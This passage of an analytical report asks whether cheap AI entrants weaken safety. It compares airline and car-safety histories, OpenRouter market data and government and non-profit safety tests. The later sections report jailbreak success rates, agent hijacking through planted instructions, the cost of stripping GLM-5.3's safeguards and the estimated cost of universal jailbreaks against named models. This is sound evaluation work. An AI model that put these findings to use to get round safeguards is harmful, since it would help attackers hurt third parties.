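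BYU News describes a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, which found that accidents were less likely when profits were far above or far below the airline's target. One possible reason is that managers who are close to a target trim safety spending to reach it, perhaps without thinking of it as a safety cut. A narrow miss would then be more dangerous than a disastrous year, and lower profits would not always mean less safety.

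Airlines rarely offer more safety at a higher price. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety*, notes that Shaked and Sutton's model predicts cautious and less cautious airlines on the same routes, each with its own customers. In practice, airlines of the same type and region usually have statistically indistinguishable safety records. Savage's explanation is that passengers would not notice the extra safety and so would not pay for it. Customers do not punish accidents heavily either. In the research Rose reviewed, an airline's share price fell by about 1.3% on the first trading day after a fatal crash, and any loss of passengers mostly ended within two months.

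#### ValuJet

ValuJet, a low-fare airline in Atlanta, began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had 52 by May 1996. It served no full meals, assigned no seats in advance and paid outside companies for heavy maintenance. On 11 May 1996, Flight 592 caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board.

The FAA's *ValuJet592 Accident Report* (2022), a copy of the original investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the fire to a maintenance contractor, SabreTech. Its mechanics had removed old oxygen generators from three ValuJet planes. These canisters make oxygen through a chemical reaction and become very hot, but nobody fitted the safety caps that prevent them from going off by accident. A shipping clerk who did not know what the canisters were had a colleague write "empty" on the paperwork, and ValuJet staff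 loaded five boxes of them into the hold. One mechanic recalled working 12-hour shifts seven days a week under great pressure to finish on time.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) blames SabreTech for mishandling the generators, ValuJet for failing to supervise its contractor, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in holds of that type. The NTSB had asked for both in 1988, after a fire on an American Airlines flight. The FAA refused in 1993, partly because it judged that the costs outweighed the benefits. About 2,800 older aircraft needed the change, so this gap was not limited to low-cost newcomers.

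The FAA had been worried about ValuJet for some time. Its Atlanta office had asked for more inspectors, but headquarters refused because its staffing formula didn't account for an airline's rapid growth. On 14 February 1996, headquarters staff recommended in a report that the FAA consider immediate recertification, which would have required the airline to prove again that it was fit to fly. Neither ValuJet nor the Atlanta office saw the report until after the crash. The FAA began a special inspection that month, but none of the 306 checks it had made by 1 May took place at SabreTech or any other company that did ValuJet's heavy maintenance.

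After the crash, the FAA acted much more forcefully. ValuJet stopped flying on 18 June under an agreement with the agency. When it returned on 30 September, it was allowed up to nine aircraft at first and had to retrain its pilots and use far fewer contractors. The FAA told all airlines to audit their major maintenance contractors and to get its approval before using new ones. FlightGlobal reported that the agency also planned to limit the growth of new carriers. The newcomer's accident also led the incumbents to promise, through their trade association in November, that they would voluntarily install smoke detectors in the holds, which the FAA had declined to require three years earlier. Ten months after the promise, the NTSB knew of no aircraft that had one in service.

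ValuJet was an extreme case, but new airlines had higher accident rates on average in the early 1990s. *Aviation Safety* (1996), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that airlines no more than five years old had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures from 1990 to 1994, compared with 0.36 at older airlines. Most of the gap came from new airlines with larger aircraft, which had a rate of 1.35, compared with 0.30 for their established counterparts. The published rates imply that these new airlines had only about four accidents, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Incidents were more numerous than accidents and also occurred more often at new airlines, at 8.1 per 100,000 departures compared with 5.4 at established ones.

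Inspectors visited large new airlines about three times as often as large established ones, but GAO found no clear tendency to concentrate on the new airlines with the worst records. GAO had already reported in 1987 that the FAA cut its inspection force while deregulation was increasing the number of airlines. In 2005, GAO's *Aviation Safety* still counted 99 passenger airlines outside the FAA's main oversight system, although the FAA did inspect them under other procedures. Those airlines had carried about 200 million people the year before. Safety rules written for a few large companies can remain in force while the number of companies grows too large for the staff who enforce them.

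### Chinese cars in European crash tests

The first Chinese car on sale in Europe was the Landwind, a two-tonne four-wheel drive. The German motoring association ADAC crash-tested one in 2005 and gave it no stars out of five, according to GoAuto's *Zero-star Landwind* (2005). The test resembled those run by Euro NCAP, the independent European programme that rates new cars for safety, but the result was not an official rating. Carsales reported that an ADAC spokesman called it the worst result in the organisation's 20 years of testing.

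A second failure followed in 2007, when the low-cost Brilliance BS6 got one star in a crash test. An ADAC spokesman said in DW's *Chinese Car Crumples* (2007) that a person in a real accident "would hardly have a chance". Just Auto reported that most European-made cars got four or five stars at the time, and that ADAC found the BS6's safety cell, the rigid structure around the occupants, too soft.

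Later results were much better.

| Year | Model | Tested by | Stars (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Landwind four-wheel drive | ADAC | 0 |
| 2007 | Brilliance BS6 | ADAC | 1 |
| 2010 | Landwind CV9 | Euro NCAP | 2 |
| 2011 | Geely Emgrand EC7 and MG6 | Euro NCAP | 4 |
| 2026 | AION UT, Geely E2 and Leapmotor B05 | Euro NCAP | 5 |

The table understates the improvement, because Euro NCAP has made its tests harder over the years. Euro NCAP (2010) announced that the CV9 was the first Chinese-made car it had tested, and that ten of the 14 cars in the same round got five stars. The Emgrand and the MG6 later scored as well as a Jaguar and a Jeep in the same round, according to the South China Morning Post's *Flying the flag for safety*. Euro NCAP (2026) gave five stars to all three Chinese models in its September results, under rules it had tightened that year.

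This is the clearest catch-up effect in the four histories, and customers seem to have caused much of it. Dealers in Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands were already selling the Landwind, and its poor result did not stop them. But Euro NCAP describes that first attempt to enter Europe as unsuccessful, and Landwind advertised its next model as redesigned for European safety standards. Carsales reported that the carmaker SAIC postponed a European launch in 2007, saying it wanted the car to meet export safety standards. CarAdvice's *Brilliance achieves 3 star Euro NCAP no BS* reports that the BS6 got three stars only 79 days after its one-star result, so the company could fix at least some of the problem quickly once it had a reason to.

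Better engineering also contributed. Geely, for instance, bought Volvo Cars, a company known for safety, in 2010. But the improvement has been uneven. Chery's Tiggo 7 and 8 got four stars in Euro NCAP's 2025 tests, and the five-star Geely E2 protected the driver's legs poorly in one simulated crash. The ratings cover the versions that carmakers sell in Europe, so they do not show how safe the same companies' cars are in countries without such tests.

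A Euro NCAP rating combines protection for people inside and outside the car. The Leapmotor B05, for example, earned full marks for limiting pelvis and thigh injuries to anyone it hits. Drivers might not pay extra to protect pedestrians, but a carmaker that wants five stars to attract drivers has to consider pedestrians too. An AI rating could work the same way if it combined reliability, which customers want, with safeguards against misuse, which mostly protect other people. It would need a minimum score for each, or developers could earn a high rating through reliability alone.

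In the same 2026 results, the Cupra Raval, a small electric car from the Volkswagen group, got four stars with standard equipment and five with an optional safety pack. Euro NCAP would have preferred the equipment to be standard, but accepted that selling it separately kept the car affordable. The Chinese models got five stars without such a pack. Cupra may have been responding to pressure from cheap rivals, although carmakers sold safety equipment as an extra long before Chinese brands were serious competitors. Euro NCAP limits the practice by requiring carmakers to fit the equipment to a minimum share of cars and to make it standard over time.

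### Who could see the danger and who could stop the sale

None of the four histories clearly shows cheap entrants causing established companies to lower their safety standards.

| Case | Could buyers judge safety? | Who was at risk | Who could refuse market access | Established companies' standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant milk | No, and the official test was misleading | Buyers' children | Inspectors and importing countries | Several leading dairies sold contaminated milk |
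| Hoverboards | No, until certified boards carried a label | Riders and anyone near a fire | Retailers, customs officers and the CPSC | No earlier standard existed |
| Airlines | Hardly at all | Mostly passengers | The FAA | Accident rates kept falling |
| Cars | Yes, from star ratings | Occupants and other road users | Governments, but not Euro NCAP | No clear decline |

The milk case comes closest to showing that cheap entrants erode leaders' standards, because leading companies were involved, but the faulty test is enough to explain what happened. The airline case has the best evidence, and there the incumbents improved while the newcomers pulled the average down. This fits the idea that entrants usually affect average safety more by changing the mix of companies than by changing how incumbents behave, though the FAA's rules may have prevented incumbents from lowering their standards in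 response.

Blocking unsafe products worked faster than informing customers. Retailers and the CPSC changed the hoverboard market within months, while Chinese cars took about six years to go from no stars to four. But the ratings gave carmakers a reason to keep improving, whereas a certificate gives a company no reason to do more than pass. Blocking also depends on knowing what to look for. Chinese inspectors had the power to stop the milk but tested for the wrong thing, and the FAA had the power to ground ValuJet but did not check the contractor that packed the oxygen generators.

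Regulators sometimes put newcomers under the same duties as incumbents, as they did with emergency calls over internet telephones. In AI, this is hardest to do with open-weight models. Cloud companies could refuse to host a model, as Amazon refused to sell hoverboards, but private copies would stay in use. A recall would not help either, because someone who plans to misuse a model wants to keep it, unlike the owner of a hoverboard that catches fire.

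In all four cases, many of the people at risk were customers or their families, so buyers had a reason to care once they learned of the danger. Most victims of a biological weapon would have no such link to the AI developer. AI entrants may therefore catch up on reliability, as Chinese carmakers caught up on crash protection, without the same pressure to catch up on safeguards against weapons development.

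## Usage and price data on cheap AI models

Cheap entrants can put pressure on a leading AI developer only if they take its customers or seem likely to. On one large marketplace, Chinese models' share of American companies' use rose from a few percent to around half in little more than a year. Yet the leading developers' sales grew over the same period, and OpenAI and Anthropic together still earn about ten times as much as the main Chinese developers.

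### Use on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of competing models. It measures use in tokens, the basic units of text that a model processes (Chu, 2026, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*). A token is usually a short word or part of a longer one, so 100,000 English words come to roughly 130,000 tokens.

In the first half of 2025, Chinese models handled 4.5% of the tokens that US companies used on OpenRouter. Quartz, citing figures CNBC published on 7 July 2026, reports that their share was above 30% in every week from 8 February 2026 and peaked at 46%. Other estimates for July are higher. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) gives about 60%, and the investor Minevich (2026), in *The AI 'death zone' is here*, gives 58% for mid-July. The estimates may cover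 different weeks or average them differently, but all show a steep rise.

The newest figures, which cover users worldwide, show that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most used models were Chinese, and they accounted for 53% of the tokens. The other three were American and accounted for 9%. All other models accounted for the remaining 38%. One small DeepSeek model processed 65 trillion tokens, almost a third of the total.

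The platform has grown quickly, which these shares don't show. A year earlier, it handled 7.18 trillion tokens a week, and the three American models alone now process more than twice that total. Most of the Chinese models' volume is therefore new use rather than work they took from incumbents.

Some of the usage of cheap models did come from incumbents. Lindy, an AI assistant startup, moved all its Claude requests to DeepSeek in mid-2026, which reportedly cut the cost of running its models by 90%. eWeek reports that DoorDash and Airbnb adopted Chinese models as cheaper alternatives to OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and Fortune (2026) reports that startups and Fortune 500 companies are doing the same to control their AI budgets.

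Tokens measure the mix effect better than revenue does, because a cheap answer can do as much harm as an expensive one. The invented block rates from the start had incumbents stopping 95% of harmful requests and entrants stopping 40%. At those rates, a rise in the entrants' share of tokens from 4.5% to 46% would lower the average block rate from 92.5% to about 70%. The real change depends on the real block rates and any filters that hosting companies add.

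Over the 12 months before the surge of early 2026, Chinese models averaged 11% of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter. Incumbents were therefore losing few of these customers in 2025, which also limits how much the entrants can explain any weakening of safety standards that year.

### Revenue and profit

OpenRouter's figures exclude consumer apps such as ChatGPT, models that companies run on their own computers, and requests that customers send directly to a developer or through a cloud company. Its users have also chosen a service that makes it easy to switch between models, so they probably care more about price than most customers do.

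Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. Anthropic's models account for about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, according to Minevich. This implies that customers pay about seven times as much per token for Anthropic's models as they do on average for all others. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as the Chinese models gained share.

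In September 2026, the research firm Rhodium Group compared the companies' total annualised revenue, which it estimated by multiplying a recent month's revenue by 12. It put Anthropic at $65 billion and OpenAI at $40 billion, and the largest Chinese developers, ByteDance and Alibaba, at about $4 billion and $2.4 billion, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). Some entrants are growing quickly from a low base. Z.ai's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

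The incumbents grew as well. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Judging by Rhodium's figures, investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion each in September. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November, according to the Associated Press. One sign of a slowdown is that OpenAI's annualised revenue barely changed in October and November, according to The Wall Street Journal, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The incumbents might still have earned more without cheap competitors.

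The difference in profit matters for safety because much safety work costs the same whatever a company's size. The table combines Rhodium's estimates of revenue and gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. The last column is based on an illustrative safety programme costing $100 million a year.

| Developer | Annualised revenue | Gross margin | Gross profit | Safety programme as a share of gross profit |
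|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 65% | $42 billion | 0.2% |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | 26% | $470 million | 21% |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | 45% | $225 million | 44% |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 18% | $144 million | 69% |

These estimates are rough, and gross profit also has to pay for research and training. But low prices clearly squeeze entrants' safety budgets far more than incumbents'. Similarly, lower profits were associated with more accidents at small airlines, but not clearly at the largest ones. Anthropic could afford the programme even if it lost most of its customers. If it cut testing now, the time testing takes would be a likelier reason than the cost.

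### Prices, and the incumbents' own cheap models

An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Individual comparisons vary much more. Park gives the widest price gap, and Willison (2026) gives the narrowest in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

| Cheaper model | Compared with | Price |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | $0.14 against $5.00 per million input tokens |
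| DeepSeek V4-Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | About one-twelfth |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | About one-fifth |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Half |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | The same |

Input tokens are the text a user sends to the model. At these prices, reading a 100,000-word novel costs about 2 cents with V4 Flash and 65 cents with GPT-5.5. V4 Flash is a small model and GPT-5.5 is a flagship, so GLM-5.2 is a fairer comparison. It came within one percentage point of Opus 4.8 on a well-known test of agent tasks.

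Prices per token can mislead because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so Rhodium compared the cost of a standard task. According to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026), most leading Chinese models cost between $0.04 and $0.50 per task, compared with $2 to $4 for the most expensive version of Claude. The Chinese models were this cheap even after a round of price increases in 2026.

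Incumbents sell cheap models too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest price at which any model reached a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In one example involving only OpenAI's models, o3 cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to score 75% on a PhD-level science exam. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

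The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that open models are less of a threat than they appear because the leading companies' models are getting better and cheaper. A customer who wants a cheap model therefore may not have to leave OpenAI. But the entrants' prices are falling too, and customers comparing suppliers care about the price gap when they choose. The gaps were large in mid-2026 even though OpenAI's prices were falling fast.

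Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a given level of ability falls fastest at the start, by 66% a quarter, and only half as fast two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for an ability nobody else offers, until competitors and better technology bring the price down. If that is right, an incumbent earns its best margins in the first few months after a release, so two extra months of testing could be expensive. Other incumbents also shorten that period, so this pressure would exist without cheap models, though cheap models add to it.

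### How far behind the entrants are

The race models suggested that the pressure an entrant puts on release dates depends on how far it trails the leader. Estimates of that gap range from two to ten months.

By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight models have mostly been two to six months behind at release, with no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December 2026, so the best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one by about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates from other tests. The average lag was about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026, but about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

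The measured lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, puts the gap at six to nine months.

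A model's standing can also change within weeks. When Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on its index, three points below the best model at the time. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anthropic had released a stronger model in between, though some of the difference may be due to changes the firm makes to the index's tests from time to time.

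With gaps this size, the entrants are rarely competing to be first, but an incumbent that delayed a release by half a year could find a cheaper model of about the same ability already on sale.

### How the entrants became cheap

In 2022 the United States began restricting China's access to the most advanced AI chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Minevich argues that scarcity pushed Chinese developers towards efficient designs. One such design, the "mixture of experts", saves computation by using only a few of a model's many parts for each token. State support lowered their costs further.

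Investors also cover some of the cost, so today's prices may not last. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (roughly $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, and MiniMax spent two and a half times its revenue on research in the first half of the year. According to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026), further expansion probably depends on the stock market.

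Releasing a model's weights pushes prices down further, because any company with suitable computers can then sell access to the model. According to 张's *国内"AI六小龙"营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, twelve other companies were selling access to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter a day after its release on 26 August 2026. By 15 September there were 26, and eight of them charged less than Z.ai. Use of the model grew by 17% in those 20 days, but Z.ai's share of it fell from 88% to 22%. The same analysis, based on research by Epoch AI, estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

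An entrant in this position gets little of the money that could pay for safety work, even when its model is popular. Moonshot is trying to get more of it through its licence for Kimi K3, which requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year. Moonshot has reportedly asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from the model. In *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*, Dina (2026) reports that, according to Goldman Sachs, Chinese developers could start charging cloud companies to host their models. It is uncertain whether courts would enforce such a licence, because the legal status of copyright in model weights is unsettled.

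#### The distillation allegations

Some American companies and officials say that entrants also saved money by copying competitors' models without permission, through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers, and developers often do it with their own models. Anthropic has alleged that Alibaba distilled Claude on a large scale without permission.

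The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, responded that the government could sanction foreign models built with stolen American technology. Enforcing such sanctions would be difficult. Kristy Loke, a researcher at the MATS programme, says that nobody can stop a downloaded model at a port, unlike the Huawei telephone equipment that America banned in 2018. eWeek adds that a crackdown might lead companies to hide their use of Chinese models rather than end it.

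A competitor's allegation does not establish how much distillation contributed to any model's ability or price. If it contributed a lot, some entrants depend on the incumbents' continued progress and would find it hard to overtake them through distillation. Distillation could also transfer abilities faster than protections, because a student model learns from the original model's answers but does not acquire the incumbent's filters and account monitoring.

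### What buyers pay for

Customers hesitate to use Chinese models, mostly because of data security. Quartz, citing The New York Times, reports that developers worry about the safety of their data and about Z.ai's relationship with the Chinese government. The US Commerce Department put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in 2025. A business can avoid sending its data to China by running the model itself or using an American intermediary, and some seem satisfied with that. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 became one of the five most used models at LaunchLemonade, which supplies AI agents to regulated industries.

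Minevich says that self-hosting removes much of the objection to entrants' models in regulated sectors. This is close to the test proposed earlier, of whether customers' reluctance disappears once they can run an entrant's model on their own computers. Self-hosting doesn't change what the model refuses to do or how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, so customers whose worries it resolves were not asking for more refusals or more testing.

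Many customers also pay more for quality, which includes some kinds of reliability. Anthropic's half of the spending on OpenRouter shows that many will pay a high price per token for some work. But the spending figures do not show whether customers are paying for fewer mistakes or for the ability to do harder tasks, and they may be paying mostly for the second.

Buyers also want dependable access. In June 2026, OpenAI held back several models under pressure from the US government, and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models were under export restrictions for some weeks. Quartz reports that many businesses looked for alternatives as a result. Restricting a leading model can therefore send customers to entrants, whether or not the restriction makes the model safer.

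There is no comparable sign of customers paying for protection against catastrophic misuse. Lindy's chief executive talked about the "cost curve", and Airbnb's called Alibaba's Qwen "very good" and "fast and cheap". The chief executive of Kong, a software company that manages traffic to AI models, said use of open-weight models had surged because flagship models were "too expensive". These are only a few public remarks, and contracts might include safety terms that executives don't mention to reporters. A survey asking buyers to choose between models with different prices and safety testing would be much better evidence.

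### Does AI fit disruption theory?

King and Baatartogtokh's survey divided the theory of disruptive innovation into four elements. AI clearly meets the first, because the incumbents were improving when the entrants arrived and still are. On the index Raschka uses, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 in early December 2026, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The most capable AI models overshoot what customers need for routine work, but not for hard tasks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that most corporate AI work does not need the most capable model. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, compared using one for everyday tasks to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". The newsletter Interconnects observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and its author still pays for them. The theory requires only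 that incumbents exceed the needs of a group of customers at the bottom of the market, and in AI that group is large. If customers were weighted by spending, AI would probably fail the survey's stricter test of overshooting *most* customers.

Incumbents can also respond, which is the third element of Christensen's theory. OpenAI sells cheap models, though it is not clear how profitable they are. But in the theory incumbents fail to respond, whereas OpenAI is defending the low end of the market. Anthropic's small share of tokens and large share of spending look more like the retreat to demanding customers that he described.

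The fourth element, displacement, has not occurred. American models' share of tokens on OpenRouter fell from about 70% to 30% in a year, but a company whose revenue is growing this fast is not struggling. AI in late 2026 therefore resembles the early stage of a disruption, which may or may not continue. Christensen and colleagues expect market share to fall before profits do, so healthy profits are weak evidence that the incumbents are safe.

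The entrants' most capable models fit the theory least well. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive automation, a classic low-end market. But Kimi K3.1 Pro costs as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and competes for the coding and agent work that earns the incumbents much of their money. Such direct competition is more likely than low-end competition to shorten incumbents' testing, though any such effect would date only from the summer of 2026.

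## Safety tests of cheap and leading models

When customers move from an incumbent to an entrant, average safety falls only if the entrant's models are less safe. Entrants rarely publish enough to show whether they are. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models, only nine of which had them by launch day. The companies may have tested others privately. Most of the evidence therefore comes from tests by governments, non-profits and competitors.

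### GLM-5.2 and its American rivals

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the US Department of Commerce, has made the most detailed comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) covers an open-weight model that Z.ai had released three weeks earlier. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and in hacking it was close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts its hacking ability in a similar range.

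The strongest American models scored well above GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible milestones, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

CAISI also tested how the model handles misuse. It sent the model 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first directly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards). It also gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building an attack but state no malicious purpose, and asked it a private set of sensitive biology questions. Finally, it tried to hijack the model. In a hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads while working for someone else.

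| Test | GLM-5.2's result | Who the protection is mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking with public attacks | Never hijacked | The customer |
| Openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most, even with a jailbreak | Outsiders |
| Building an attack, no stated purpose | Refused none of ten | Outsiders |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered far more than US models, but fewer than other Chinese models | Outsiders |

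GLM-5.2 did best at resisting hijacking, which costs businesses money and which they can test for. When CAISI used software to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 was still easier to hijack than closed American models, but it held out longer than the other open-weight models. Its answers to biology questions fell furthest short of the American models' answers, a gap few customers have a reason to care about. These results fit the idea that entrants first improve the kinds of safety their customers want, though not perfectly, because refusing openly malicious requests also protects people other than customers.

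Some of these tests were small. A model that refuses a quarter of all attack-building tasks would still refuse none in a set of ten about one time in 18.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, as a customer who downloads the model might. In the misuse and hijacking tests, the American models ran with the filters that the public gets. This fairly compares the products people can use, which is what matters for a mix effect, but it does not show which company is better at training a model to refuse. Z.ai's online service, which CAISI did not test, may block more than the downloaded model.

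In August 2026, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The biology tasks could serve either legitimate or harmful research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking benchmark on it.

The two sets of results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks were more like ExploitBench than like CAISI's openly malicious requests. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on how malicious a request sounds than on how dangerous the task is.

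### DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI had found much weaker safeguards in DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It reported that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow a hijacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the weights locally, so these results also exclude any filters on DeepSeek's own service.

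GLM-5.2 did better nine months later, but part of the improvement may reflect differences between companies rather than progress over time. GLM-5.2 comes from a different company, and in the biology test of July 2026 it also answered fewer questions than the other Chinese models. CAISI's reports on newer DeepSeek and Kimi models do little to resolve this. The December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking covers ability and political censorship, and the May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers ability and cost.

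CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, jointly tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026, reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the hacking tasks the testers set.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, refuses many more direct requests. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, tested it in November 2026 and found that it answered 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but up to 99.4% under one kind of jailbreak (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). Anyone can check in a few minutes whether a model refuses direct requests, but testing its resistance to jailbreaks takes more skill. An entrant that wants to look responsible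 may therefore improve direct refusals well before it improves resistance to jailbreaks.

The size of the mix effect depends heavily on which of these figures applies. Chinese models' share of American companies' OpenRouter use rose from 4.5% to 46%. If every entrant answered 94% of malicious requests and every incumbent 8%, that rise would increase the proportion answered from about 12% to 48%. If entrants answered only 0.3%, it would add at most about a tenth of a percentage point. The true figure also depends on how many people with bad intentions know a working jailbreak.

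### Hacking ability without the safeguards

Weak safeguards are more dangerous in a more capable model. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. It also had each model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this longer test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because the institute has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

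In the joint test, Kimi K3 on average reached step 17 of the same network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended business networks if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. No defenders were watching the simulated network, so a real attack would usually be harder.

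The testers turned off the American models' filters for these comparisons to measure the models' full ability. Public users of these models therefore get less help with an attack than the testers did, while anyone running an open-weight model privately can use its full ability. A criminal may therefore find an open-weight model that is six months behind more useful than the leading model. "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters, making a similar point.

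Trained refusals are among the few protections that remain once a developer has published a model's weights. They may offer little protection even before anyone removes them, since they barely hindered UK AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Low prices also help attackers. At advertised prices, one full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude.

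Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was a large advance. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises a comparison that Anthropic published on 29 September. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for public release. That difference could be chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded.

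According to Vonk, removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to publicise such dangers. But Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai itself delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability.

### Weak safeguards in closed models

Closed American models also differ widely. In July 2026, FAR.AI tried several hundred thousand prompts on four of them and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

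| Model | Developer | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 |

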